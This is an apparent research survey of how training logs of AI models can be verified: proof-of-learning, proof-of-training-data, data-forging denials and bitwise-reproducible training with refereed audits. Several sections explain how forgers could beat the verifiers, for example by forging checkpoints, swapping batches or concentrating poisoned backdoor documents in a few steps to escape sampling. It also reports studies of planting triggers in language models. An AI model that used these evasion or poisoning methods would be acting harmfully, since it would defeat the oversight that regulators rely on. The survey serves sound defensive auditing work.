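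Verifiers need incentives too. If cheating is unprofitable, almost nobody cheats, so a lazy verifier can approve every log without checking it and nearly always be right. Zhao and colleagues therefore have provers train some stages with a different seed, also set by the system, and pay verifiers for finding these stages. In their experiments, 20% of the stages used a different seed.

The tests used small image classifiers and one computer with a consumer graphics card. When each verifier checked 50 of the 1,000 stages, it took 6.1% as long as training. Five verifiers check the same stages independently, so their combined time is about 30% of the training time. Using a single computer also avoids the hardest part of requiring an exact match, which is getting identical results on different computers.

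The guarantee applies only to provers who care about the reward and the cost of computing. In the table, the prover that skipped 1% of its stages still had a 90% chance of passing. That may be fine for a marketplace, but a developer who wants to hide a few forbidden training steps would probably accept those odds. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some provers may gain from delivering an incorrect model, and suggest adding methods that look for anomalies in training. There may also be nobody to pay the verifiers. *SciCheck* notes that scientific research, for example, has no external validators with a financial reason to check.

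### Asking what data could have produced the log

Chang and colleagues return to disputes over ownership and try to find a difference between honest and forged logs that holds for any method of forgery. They argue that an honest log contains a lot of information about its training data, because the data determined the path the weights took, while a forged log contains less information about any real data, because the stolen model determined the path.

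The verifier can test this without seeing the data. It searches for a small set of synthetic images that would move the weights along the path recorded in part of the log. It then trains new networks on these images and measures their accuracy on real test images, which should be higher if the log is honest.

Chang and colleagues tried this on three network architectures and two datasets, with seven forged logs for each combination. The forgeries included simple interpolation, tiny steps, and training with a hidden pull towards the stolen weights. Jia and colleagues had dismissed the hidden pull because the prover would have to declare it. Chang and colleagues reply that a verifier may not notice it if the prover submits its training method as an executable program. Logs forged with the hidden pull were usually the hardest to tell from honest training.

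With the largest sets of synthetic images, the honest log produced higher accuracy than the best forgery in all six combinations, by a factor of 1.07 to 1.41. With smaller sets, a forgery sometimes produced higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 100 synthetic images were too few for the honest log to beat the forgeries on any of the three networks. It is encouraging that the margin generally grew with the size of the network and the number of classes, but the smallest margin with the largest sets, 7%, is thin evidence for a court case.

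The method also picks the best of several competing logs. It suits a dispute between an owner and a thief, but when a developer presents the only log, the verifier has nothing to compare it with.

The paper is more rigorous than earlier work because it states its assumptions and derives the difference between honest and forged logs from them. One assumption is that a forger can't find a way to train to the stolen weights with less computation unless the training method uses those weights. Another is that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more computation than computing an update. Both are plausible but unproven, so a forger who found a way around either could defeat the scheme.

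Chang and colleagues have a good reason to distrust rules based on observation alone. An earlier scheme tried to recognise honest logs by six statistical properties of their checkpoints. Chang and colleagues forged a log for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, saving a checkpoint every five epochs, and it matched the honest log on five of the six. The sixth property, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, was supposed to be smaller for honest logs, but it was 0.021 for the honest log and 0.019 for the forgery.

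### A fingerprint at every step

A system that Liu and Sharma published in September 2026 tries to close the gaps between the steps that a verifier repeats by taking a fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much thinner matrix and hashes the result, which is quick enough to do at every step. Liu and Sharma prove that any change to the weights that leaves the fingerprint intact must be spread across many of them. Such a change is easier to notice when the system repeats a step.

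The fingerprints tie the end of each step to the beginning of the next, so the trainer can't secretly swap the weights in between. The system also repeats a random 1% of the steps during training, using the trainer's own chips. The trainer doesn't have to store a long series of checkpoints, and the verifier doesn't have to reproduce another machine's rounding errors.

Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far larger than the networks in the earlier work. Training the largest model took at most 1.19 times the usual time and 1.11 times the usual memory. They also attacked their own fingerprint by searching for altered weights that would change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint. The system detected every altered model.

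A single false step still has only a 1% chance of being repeated. The greater difficulty is that the trainer controls the computer on which all of this happens. A small program with cryptographic keys disguised in its code signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour or extract its code, since a trainer who could would be able to sign anything. They also describe a version that replaces this assumption with a cryptographic proof, but they use the disguised program because it is faster.

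### Why nobody can prove that it is secure

Each of these repairs stops some known forgeries. Fang and colleagues found that proving a verifier stops all of them depends on aspects of how neural networks learn that nobody understands.

To set the right tolerance, the verifier would need to know how rounding errors behave throughout training. To check only some of the steps, it would also need a sample that is sure to contain a false step whenever the log contains one. Choosing such a sample requires knowing which updates were necessary to reach the final weights, or which later updates would look different if an earlier one were false. Researchers who study training algorithms have worked on similar questions for years without settling them.

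All the successful forgeries above contain steps that aren't real training, and they pass because the verifier tolerates those steps or doesn't check them. (Zhang and colleagues classified their own logs as valid, but Fang and colleagues disagree, since those logs also rely on a loose tolerance.) A forger might instead find a different path to the stolen weights on which every step is genuine. Even a verifier that repeated every step perfectly would not detect this forgery, because there would be no false step to find. Proof-of-learning would still be useful against ownership fraud if finding such a path always took at least as much computation as training.

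Proving this would require showing that knowing the final weights doesn't make it easier to find a training path to them. For simple models with a single best solution, the question is trivial because every run trained to convergence reaches the same weights. Deep networks have many good solutions and many paths to each, and it is unknown whether knowing a solution gives a shortcut to it.

Fang and colleagues looked for a shortcut experimentally. They first confirmed that a forger is very unlikely to arrive at the same weights by accident. Separately trained copies of ResNet-20 were about 71 units apart on average, which is more than the length of the weight vector itself (about 55). They then tried three ways of using the stolen weights:

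- Reordering the training data. They measured where each training example would push a new network, and not one of them pushed it closer to the stolen model, either at the start or after 200 epochs.
- Making synthetic data that would lead to the stolen weights. Getting closer to those weights tended to conflict with ordinary training, so that one measure improved while the other got worse.
- Using a special update rule that combines recent steps to get as close as possible to the stolen weights. This did bring the network steadily closer, but it was still far away after as much computation as honest training takes.

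They concluded that no such method existed at the time but warned that their experiments couldn't rule one out. Since then, no one seems to have published a fully valid path that takes less computation to produce than training. In November 2026, *SciCheck* still described proof-of-learning as open to forgeries that take less computation than training, but the known ones exploit the verifier's tolerance or its choice of steps. This is fairly weak reassurance, because the direct searches tried only a few methods, on small image classifiers.

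A verifier can avoid part of the problem by assigning the random seed before training starts, as in Zhao and colleagues' system. If training is also exactly repeatable, there is only one correct path for a given starting point, dataset and recipe. A different path to the same weights would then fail verification, even if every step on it were genuine. This doesn't help with models that developers have already trained.

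## Can a training log show which data a model learned from?

Suppose a developer trains a model on ordinary web text plus a private collection of code for exploiting security holes, then deletes the collection from the training log. The developer did the training, and used more computation than the log shows. Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to stop forgers who want to avoid the computation that training requires. This developer has already done that computation, and might do it again to keep the collection secret.

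Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term proof-of-training-data for a protocol that lets a developer show that it trained a model on a stated dataset and nothing else. The protocol has to withstand any forger with a feasible amount of computation, even one who uses more than the training did. Choi and colleagues require that the checkpoints come from training on the listed data, and that the developer be unable to find a second dataset such that honest training on it would produce the same weights.

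### Fixing the order of the data

The developer gives the verifier a log of data, settings and checkpoints, much as in proof-of-learning. The main difference is that the developer can't freely choose the random seed, because it has to calculate the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The developer picks r, a 32-bit number, which allows several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the examples, and which examples the developer holds out of training for later tests.

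If the developer changes a single character in one example, the seed changes, and so does the order of the training examples. This stops forgers from designing a batch to push the weights in a chosen direction. They would need to know the weights at that point in training, but the weights depend on the order, and the order depends on the finished dataset. Choi and colleagues also argue, without a full proof, that finding a seed whose starting weights lead to a given model would take an infeasible number of tries.

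The seed tells the verifier what order the developer should have used. The verifier still has to find out whether the checkpoints match it.

### The memorisation test

A language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure this advantage for an example d and a checkpoint W:

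M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d)

They then calculate how much it grew between one checkpoint and the next:

Δ = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a passage has a loss of 3.25 before a stretch of training and 3.05 after it, while the held-out average goes from 3.20 to 3.15. M rises from −0.05 to 0.10, so Δ is 0.15. The model improved much more on this passage than on text in general, which suggests that it trained on the passage during that stretch.

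One example is weak evidence, so the verifier samples many. To check the order, it counts how many examples from the claimed stretch have a Δ above the median for the whole training set. If the log's order were unrelated to the real one, about half would be above the median, and the chance of 65 or more out of 100 being above it would be about 0.2%.

A second calculation gives an upper limit on the share of listed examples that the developer skipped. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall in the lowest tenth of held-out Δ values. If 4% of all listed examples fall in that range, the developer can have skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of them. When the developer trained on everything it listed, the share in that range is usually much smaller than 4%, so the limit is tighter in practice.

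The tests need only the loss on each sampled example, which takes about a third as much computation as training on it. With a 1% sample, they add 1.3% to the computation used for the original training. The verifier uses more computation to retrain any stretch that looks suspicious, plus a few random ones.

### What the tests caught and missed

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They then altered the GPT-2 runs in several ways:

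| What the developer did | Memorisation test | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Joined two separate runs | Memory of earlier data stops at the join | Large jump in the weights |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No memory of the data they supposedly learned | None needed |
| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data | Distinguishes each from an honest run | Retraining can confirm it |
| Added 50% more web text, or 5% code, to one stretch | Nothing | Larger change in the weights, and retraining gives a different result |

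The test for skipped data worked on the two larger Pythia models but was too loose to be useful on the smallest.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for a regulator. The memorisation test can't reveal hidden data because the verifier doesn't have the hidden examples to measure the loss on. The verifier therefore relies on an unusually large change in the weights to decide which stretch to retrain. A developer could suppress this sign by skipping as much listed data as it secretly adds, although the test for skipped data might then detect the omission. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches, and that it can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input).

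It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where training data is generated during the run, so the developer can't hash it beforehand. This is a large gap now that developers use so much computation in the later stages of training. The developer also has to trust the verifier with the data, weights and code.

Later research supports the effect behind the test. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, reports that early experiments on Pythia found no link between the order of the data and what the model memorised, but better methods later confirmed one. In *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorisation, memory of repeated passages peaked once the model had seen all the copies and then declined. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) found much stronger traces of the data's order in a 6.9-billion-parameter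 Pythia model than in smaller ones. So the test should work at least as well on larger models, though nobody seems to have tried it on one near the frontier.

However, passing the test is weak evidence that the provider did nothing else during training. *OVIG* simulated a provider that trains on all the right data but slightly alters each update so that the model, Qwen3-4B, gets certain predictions wrong. With the memorisation test as the only check, the provider flipped 86 of 100 chosen predictions, as many as with no check. Comparing weights, as proof-of-learning does, stopped every attempt when the verifier had a checkpoint for each step, but none when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. The trial favoured the provider, because the chosen predictions were the easiest to flip and the memorisation test ran without the retraining that Choi and colleagues combine it with.

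### Swapping one batch for another

A developer might also wait to alter the log until someone complains that a model learned from their private record. The developer could then keep its real checkpoints and replace every batch that contained the record with a different batch that would have had nearly the same effect.

This is possible because a training step uses the average gradient over a batch. If two examples have gradients of 1 and 5 for some weight, the average is 3, and two other examples with gradients of 2 and 4 would move that weight by the same amount. A real network has too many weights for all of them to match exactly, but a verifier that allows for rounding errors will accept a near match. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) introduced this problem, now known as data forging, and pointed out that two datasets with no examples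 in common can lead to almost identical weights, so the final weights can't show which data a model learned from.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) turned this into a way to deny having used a record. For each batch containing the disputed record, they drew 200 random batches without it and kept the one whose gradient was closest to the original's. They counted a denial as valid if the forged log led to nearly the same weights and standard tests for detecting training data gave the same answers on both models. On small image classifiers, they reported valid denials for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST (handwritten digits) and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10.

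The method fails for unusual records. Kong and colleagues prove this for a simple model in which the disputed record differs from all the others in a direction they don't share, so no combination of them can imitate it. This helps a regulator looking for rare data, such as a few exploit manuals among ordinary web pages.

Choi and colleagues' seed also prevents this kind of forgery. Removing one record changes the seed and therefore the data order, so the real checkpoints won't match. But a developer that trained without such a seed can still try this forgery.

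### How close forged updates come

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, object that earlier researchers never compared their forgeries with the errors of honest repeats. They made the comparison on four small networks, with up to 5.7 million weights. They repeated each honest step ten times, recorded the largest difference in the weights, and then forged batches using the published methods. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the results were:

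| Number format used in training | Largest difference between honest repeats | Error of a forged batch |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | About 10^-6 | At least 10,000 times larger |
| 16-bit (float16) | 7 × 10^-5 | At least 10,000 times larger |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 6 × 10^-4 | About 100 times larger |

A verifier that first measures honest errors and sets its tolerance accordingly would reject all of these. The margin is smallest for bfloat16, which developers commonly use for large models.

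Replacing a single example is much easier, because the other examples in the batch stay the same and the training step changes little. With batches of 100 in bfloat16, the errors from forgery were sometimes no larger than those from honest training. The results varied a lot during training, and forging was hardest early on, when the model still predicted the example poorly. Suliman and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since an example usually appears once per epoch and the forger has to replace it every time. But language models are often trained on most of their text only once, so the forger may need to succeed only once.

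Setting the tolerance is also hard because errors vary between chips. In one of their examples, the verifier sees errors of about 10^-8 when it repeats steps on its own RTX 4090 and sets the limit there. An honest developer who trained on a V100 could be off by 10^-6 and fail. If the verifier raises the limit to let that developer pass, it also accepts forgeries with errors a hundred times larger than before.

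Forgers do much worse when no tolerance is allowed. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch from the same dataset could have produced a given step, and these held at every checkpoint sampled in its experiments. In a talk with the same title, Baluta proposed using the test to settle artists' lawsuits over training data. Suliman and colleagues also considered examples from outside the dataset. For a simple class of networks, they prove that two different examples can never have the same gradient, but that larger batches can have infinitely many exact substitutes. The substitutes they could construct weren't valid images, because they had pixel values that an image file can't contain. They suspect that finding valid ones is infeasible, but haven't proved it.

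Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) show in *The Measure of Deception* that the volume of data points whose gradient lies within ε of a target gradient is at most on the order of ε^((d−r)/2). Here d is the number of values that describe a data point, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data hardly affects the gradient. If d = 12 and r = 2, making ε ten times smaller makes this limit 100,000 times smaller. They conclude that forged data must look unusual and that statistical tests could expose it. Such tests might work, but rarity alone doesn't make forging hard, because a forger searches for suitable data instead of drawing it at random.

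The evidence so far suggests that a careful verifier has the advantage over a forger who has to replace whole batches, but it is unclear whether this holds when the forger only has to hide one record in a large batch. All of these results assume that the verifier repeats the training step being checked.

### Why a few hundred documents matter

Missing even a few documents can matter, because a few documents can considerably affect a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the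 trigger and behaved normally otherwise. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the number of poisoned documents needed did not clearly differ.

Souly and colleagues considered outsiders who plant text on the web, but a developer could also add the documents itself and leave them out of the log. Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, but they also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text can slowly weaken a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), however, one type of backdoor survived all the later stages of training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the poisoned models' average benchmark scores after pretraining were within a point of the clean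 models'. The poison made up 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion they trained their largest model on. If the clean documents were equally long on average, the corpus had about 155 million documents. The first row below applies the sampling formula, 1 − (1 − f)^k, to that corpus. The second row assumes that 250 documents would still be enough in a corpus 100 times larger, which they didn't test.

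| Size of the corpus | Chance that 300 random checks include a poisoned document | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 260 billion tokens | 0.05% | 1.9 million |
| 26 trillion tokens | 0.0005% | 190 million |

The number of false items is fixed here, rather than their share as in the earlier example, so the verifier has to check about 1.2% of the documents however many there are.

Checking 1.2% may be practical, since Choi and colleagues' tests already sample 1%. But if the sample includes a poisoned document that the log lists, the memorisation test will correctly confirm that the model trained on it, and somebody still has to notice that the text is malicious, which can be very difficult. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) engineered training data so that an honestly trained model scored over 99% on an auditor's dataset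 and under 30% on new data of the same kind. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't reveal the manipulation.

If the log omits the document, no sample of the log can contain it, so the verifier has to repeat the training step that used it. With batches as large as those in the GPT-2 experiment, 260 billion tokens take about 529,000 steps. The developer could put one poisoned document in each of 250 steps. A verifier would then find an affected step fairly easily, but the document would make up only about 0.3% of the batch, and its effect might be too small to distinguish from rounding errors. Or the developer could put 25 documents in each of ten steps. The effect on each step would be easier to see, but a verifier would have to repeat about 26% of the run for a 95% chance of including one of those steps. Souly and colleagues found that grouping poisoned documents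 together makes them less effective, so the developer might need more than 250. To rule out both options, a verifier would have to repeat every step and allow no rounding errors.

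## Can an outsider repeat part of a training run and get exactly the same numbers?

An outsider can get exactly the same numbers if the developer prepares for it before training starts and accepts a slower run. Ordinary training software gives slightly different results on different chips, which is why the original proof-of-learning needed a tolerance for small differences. If two computers always produced identical bits, a verifier could set the tolerance to zero and reject a log over a single wrong digit.

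### Why computers disagree about sums

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101.

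Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Two orders of addition give almost the same total at 32 bits, but after rounding to 16 bits, one total is 23.375 and the other is 23.390625.

A training step contains a huge number of sums, because every entry in the product of two matrices is a sum, often with thousands of terms. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, save time by splitting sums into parts and adding the parts in parallel. The split depends on the number of cores and the size of the memory caches, so different GPU models often add in different orders.

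Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, describe several other causes:

- Fused operations. Some chips calculate a × b + c and round once, while others round the product first. With three digits, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 is 0.0021 if the chip rounds once, but 0 if it first rounds 1.2321 to 1.23.
- Tiny values. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero. Nvidia's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.
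- Random numbers. Different kinds of chip use different random number generators, so the same seed gives each of them a different sequence.
- Division. Ordinary processors divide, whereas Nvidia's software multiplies by the reciprocal, which can change the last digit.

Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, which makes a computation give the same result each time it runs on the same machine. Bitwise reproducibility is stronger because it requires the same bits on different hardware. Srivastava and colleagues used the same software, seed and deterministic settings on three types of GPU. Repeated runs on one type matched exactly, but different types produced different models. Jia and colleagues repeated their runs on a second machine, which probably explains why deterministic operations helped them so little.

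### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues use rounding to help different GPUs produce the same numbers. If a client wants a model with 32-bit weights, the trainer calculates at 64 bits and rounds the results to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding fails to make the two runs match when a value is almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that both sides round to whole numbers. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3, and the runs start to diverge. To prevent this, the trainer keeps a log of which way it rounded. When the auditor finds "down" in the log, it rounds 2.5001 down and also gets 2.

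The auditor can't copy every rounding direction, though. If the trainer gets 2.9999 and the auditor gets 3.0001, both should end at 3. The trainer rounds up to reach 3, but an auditor who also rounded up would get 4. The log therefore gives directions only for values near the halfway point, and the auditor rounds all other values normally.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this log by training ResNet-50 for 100 epochs and fine-tuning GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Complete runs matched exactly on every pairing of the three types of GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log took up 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 96 MB for ResNet-50, so a full log of ResNet-50's roughly 78,000 steps would take up about 7.5 terabytes. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the recorded directions per step, but the trainer couldn't tell in advance which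 ones.

A dishonest trainer that knows which GPU the auditor has could try to exploit the log. It can work out where the auditor will follow its directions, try different directions there, and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this couldn't plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice, because the data and settings would still have to be correct. They also found that differences between GPUs change a model much less than shuffling its data does, but they measured accidental rounding differences, not ones a trainer had selected, and they leave the question open.

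### Finding the first disagreement

If an auditor repeats the whole run and gets a different model, a judge can't tell whether the auditor or the original trainer is lying without training the model a third time.

Srivastava and colleagues use Merkle trees to find where two training runs first differ. Each side builds a tree from the hashes of its checkpoints and reveals the root. If the roots match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the two sides compare the hashes one level down, follow the earliest branch that differs, and continue until they reach a single checkpoint. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. The judge then needs to repeat only the training between the last matching checkpoint and the first that differs. The procedure also protects an honest trainer from a false accusation.

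The approach is called optimistic because nobody repeats any of the training unless the client suspects a problem. An auditor who repeats the training has to do at least as much computation as the trainer did.

### A referee who can't train the model

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the judge's work much further. It uses refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to two or more providers and a referee settles any disagreement by recomputing one operation. The client can be the referee, even with a computer far too weak to train the model.

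Suppose two providers each train a model for 8,000 steps and save 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. Their final hashes differ, so the referee starts a dispute.

1. Each provider sends the hashes of its 20 checkpoints. The first seven match and the eighth doesn't, so the runs first diverged between steps 2,801 and 3,200.
2. Both repeat those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20th step. This narrows the dispute to steps 3,041 to 3,060.
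3. Both repeat those 20 steps and send a hash for each one. They first disagree at step 3,047.
4. Both repeat step 3,047 and send a hash for every operation in it, in a fixed order. The referee checks that these hashes combine to give the ones from the previous round, so neither provider can change its story. It then finds the first operation on which they disagree.
5. Both reveal the details of that operation: what it does, where its inputs came from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs.

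If the providers disagree about what the operation is, the referee looks it up in the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, a Merkle proof shows which input belongs to the agreed checkpoint or an earlier operation. If they disagree only about the output, the referee asks for the inputs and does the calculation itself.

The dispute takes five rounds, plus one more exchange if the referee needs the inputs. A run of a million steps would take only two more rounds. Each provider repeats 421 steps, about 5% of its run. Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing one operation takes the referee about a hundredth of the resources needed to repeat the whole step.

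The providers could repeat even less of the run by saving more checkpoints. For a model with 8 billion weights, 20 checkpoints need a few hundred gigabytes of storage. Saving 100 checkpoints per round would let the providers repeat only about 1% of the run, but would need a few terabytes.

This works only if honest providers always get identical results. Arun and colleagues therefore built RepOps, a library of reproducible operators, versions of common operations that add numbers in the same order on every chip. In a matrix product, the GPU can calculate different entries in parallel, but it adds the terms within each entry one at a time.

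Training is slower because less work runs in parallel. A Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer to train on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on the older T4. If two providers both run the training on A100s, the client pays for about 3.3 times the usual computation. These tests used 32-bit numbers, and each run had to fit on one GPU.

The referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. Otherwise it can accept a false one, and if the providers all agree on the same false result, no dispute starts. Arun and colleagues warn that providers might collude or share a fault, for example because they rent the same data centre. For a frontier model, it may be hard to find even two independent organisations with enough chips.

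### A model that anyone can audit

Gensyn, the company where most of RepOps' developers work, has since extended the library to large clusters and used it to train a language model, Open-1B. Donaghy and colleagues published the model's weights, training data, code and checkpoints, along with software for repeating any of its training steps. Open-1B has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Training took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs.

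To repeat a step, an auditor needs the same data in the same order. Most training software divides data among GPUs in a way that depends on how many there are. Gensyn instead used the random seed and the list of data files to define a single sequence of text passages. The number of GPUs affects which GPU reads a passage, but not which step uses it.

At each step, the cluster also has to add together the gradients from all 48 GPUs, which it does in a fixed order, first within each machine and then between machines. A single computer can follow the same order by doing each GPU's share in turn. Gensyn chose one rule for every chip to handle each of the other causes of disagreement. For example, Apple's GPUs can't keep tiny values, so the software makes all other chips discard them too. It also calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

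Gensyn recorded a hash at every step and published a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can load a checkpoint, repeat a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and compare the resulting hash with the recorded one. To audit a step between two checkpoints, the auditor would presumably have to start from the earlier checkpoint and repeat every step up to that one.

Auditing one step is practical, but auditing the whole run would take many people. At the speed Gensyn measured on a machine with eight H100s, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and about 2.4 years for the run. Home computers would take longer. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each certify a few steps, though everyone else would then have to trust the volunteers or repeat their work.

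The developers give no figure for how much of the run outsiders have audited, but they describe a check of their own. Engineering problems forced them to restart training several times from earlier checkpoints, and they compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the first attempt. This is useful evidence, but it comes from their own cluster.

Auditors would have to check more steps if fewer of them were false. If a developer had hidden poisoned documents in only ten steps, auditors would have to check about 21,000 steps for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

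Reproducibility made training much slower. Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with a well-optimised version of PyTorch, the most common training software, on the same model and data:

| Number of machines (eight H100s each) | PyTorch, 16-bit (tokens per second) | Reproducible, 16-bit | Reproducible, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 (12.2 times slower) | 42,100 (6.8 times slower) |
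| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 (8.8 times slower) | 217,500 (5.2 times slower) |

Gensyn trained Open-1B mostly with 8-bit arithmetic to recover some of the lost speed. The paper's headline slowdown of about five times compares this 8-bit training with 16-bit training, and the slowdown is considerably larger when both use the same precision. The fivefold figure also excludes the time spent hashing, about six seconds per step. With hashing on, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times fewer than with PyTorch. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of the hashing time by moving that work onto the GPUs.

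The 8-bit arithmetic also made the model worse. Its final loss was about 0.2 higher than the 16-bit PyTorch version's, so its perplexity was about 22% higher. Open-1B shows that exact audits are possible for a real language model trained on a cluster, but few commercial developers would accept these drawbacks voluntarily.

### Repeating steps on the same kind of chip

A verifier can avoid most of this slowdown by repeating steps on the hardware that performed them. The software then only has to be deterministic on that hardware, rather than give the same bits on every chip.

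Liu and Sharma's system repeats a 1% sample of training steps on the trainer's own GPUs. It also records hashes of short passages of the training data, so someone who has a copy of a test question can check whether the model trained on it.

In tests, the system almost always detected amounts of altered data large enough to poison a model. But the alterations were spread evenly across training, which makes detection easier. If a trainer put 250 poisoned documents in 250 different steps, repeating 1% of the steps would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If the trainer put them all in ten steps, the chance would be under 10%.

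Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, use a separate auditor with the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. They study LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The provider commits to a record of every step and saves its complete training state at regular intervals, usually every five steps. It learns which steps the auditor will repeat only after it has done this. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly. The recording and deterministic operations made training of a 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower, and the slowdown was greater with longer texts.

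Xia and colleagues also tried to choose the steps more cleverly. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual their reported loss and weight changes are. It spends about 80% of its checks on the top 15% and draws the rest at random from all the remaining steps. They tested this on a 100-step run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| What the provider did wrong | Random checks needed for a 90% chance of selecting a false step | Checks needed with the ranking | Change in audit time |
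|---|---|---|---|
| Used four times the agreed step size, in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Used four times the agreed step size, in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| Skipped the weight update, in 5 steps | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

The ranking wastes checks when the false steps look normal, as the skipped updates did here. Xia and colleagues knew which steps were false and used this to calculate the number of checks. A real auditor wouldn't know this, so the calculated reduction in checks is a best case.

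### Keeping a tolerance but measuring it better

*OVIG* lets providers and auditors use different chips without special operators. Like proof-of-learning, it accepts small differences, but it compares gradients instead of weights. After repeating a stretch of training, an auditor calculates one gradient with its own final weights and another with the provider's, using the same batch for both, and compares the two entry by entry.

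The allowed difference comes from a short honest run repeated on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. The system sets separate limits for the median difference, the 90th percentile and other points in the distribution, then triples each limit for safety. Separate limits help expose a provider that makes large changes to a few entries, which a single overall distance could hide.

In the tests, the system detected every provider that dropped part of a batch, reused old gradients, altered the input or secretly used lower precision. It also stopped every attempt to flip chosen predictions, even with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, a gap at which comparing weights had failed. Increasing the gap between checkpoints from one step to 2,000 reduced the estimated storage for a million-step run from 90.6 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. Checking 5% of that run would add about 14% to the total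 computation.

These are good results, but the limits have to suit the dataset. When the researchers set the limits using a mathematics dataset and applied them to a dataset of general instructions, 1.1% of the honest stretches failed. At that rate, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 stretches about 24% of the time. Setting new limits for each dataset should help. The design also doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser state, and a provider whose changes stay within the limits will pass.

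### What the auditor gets to see

The systems ask for different kinds of trust, and most of them give the auditor a lot of information:

| System | Must the results match exactly? | Who has to be honest? | What does the checker receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Yes, with help from the rounding log | At least one auditor | Data, settings and weights |
| Arun and colleagues | Yes | At least one provider | Data and starting weights |
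| Donaghy and colleagues | Yes | The volunteers whose audits people rely on | Everything, since it is public |
| Liu and Sharma | Yes, on the trainer's chips | No second party, but the trainer must be unable to subvert the signing program | Starting and final weights, and hashes of the data |
| Xia and colleagues | Yes, on matching chips | The auditor | Checkpoints and batches for the selected steps |
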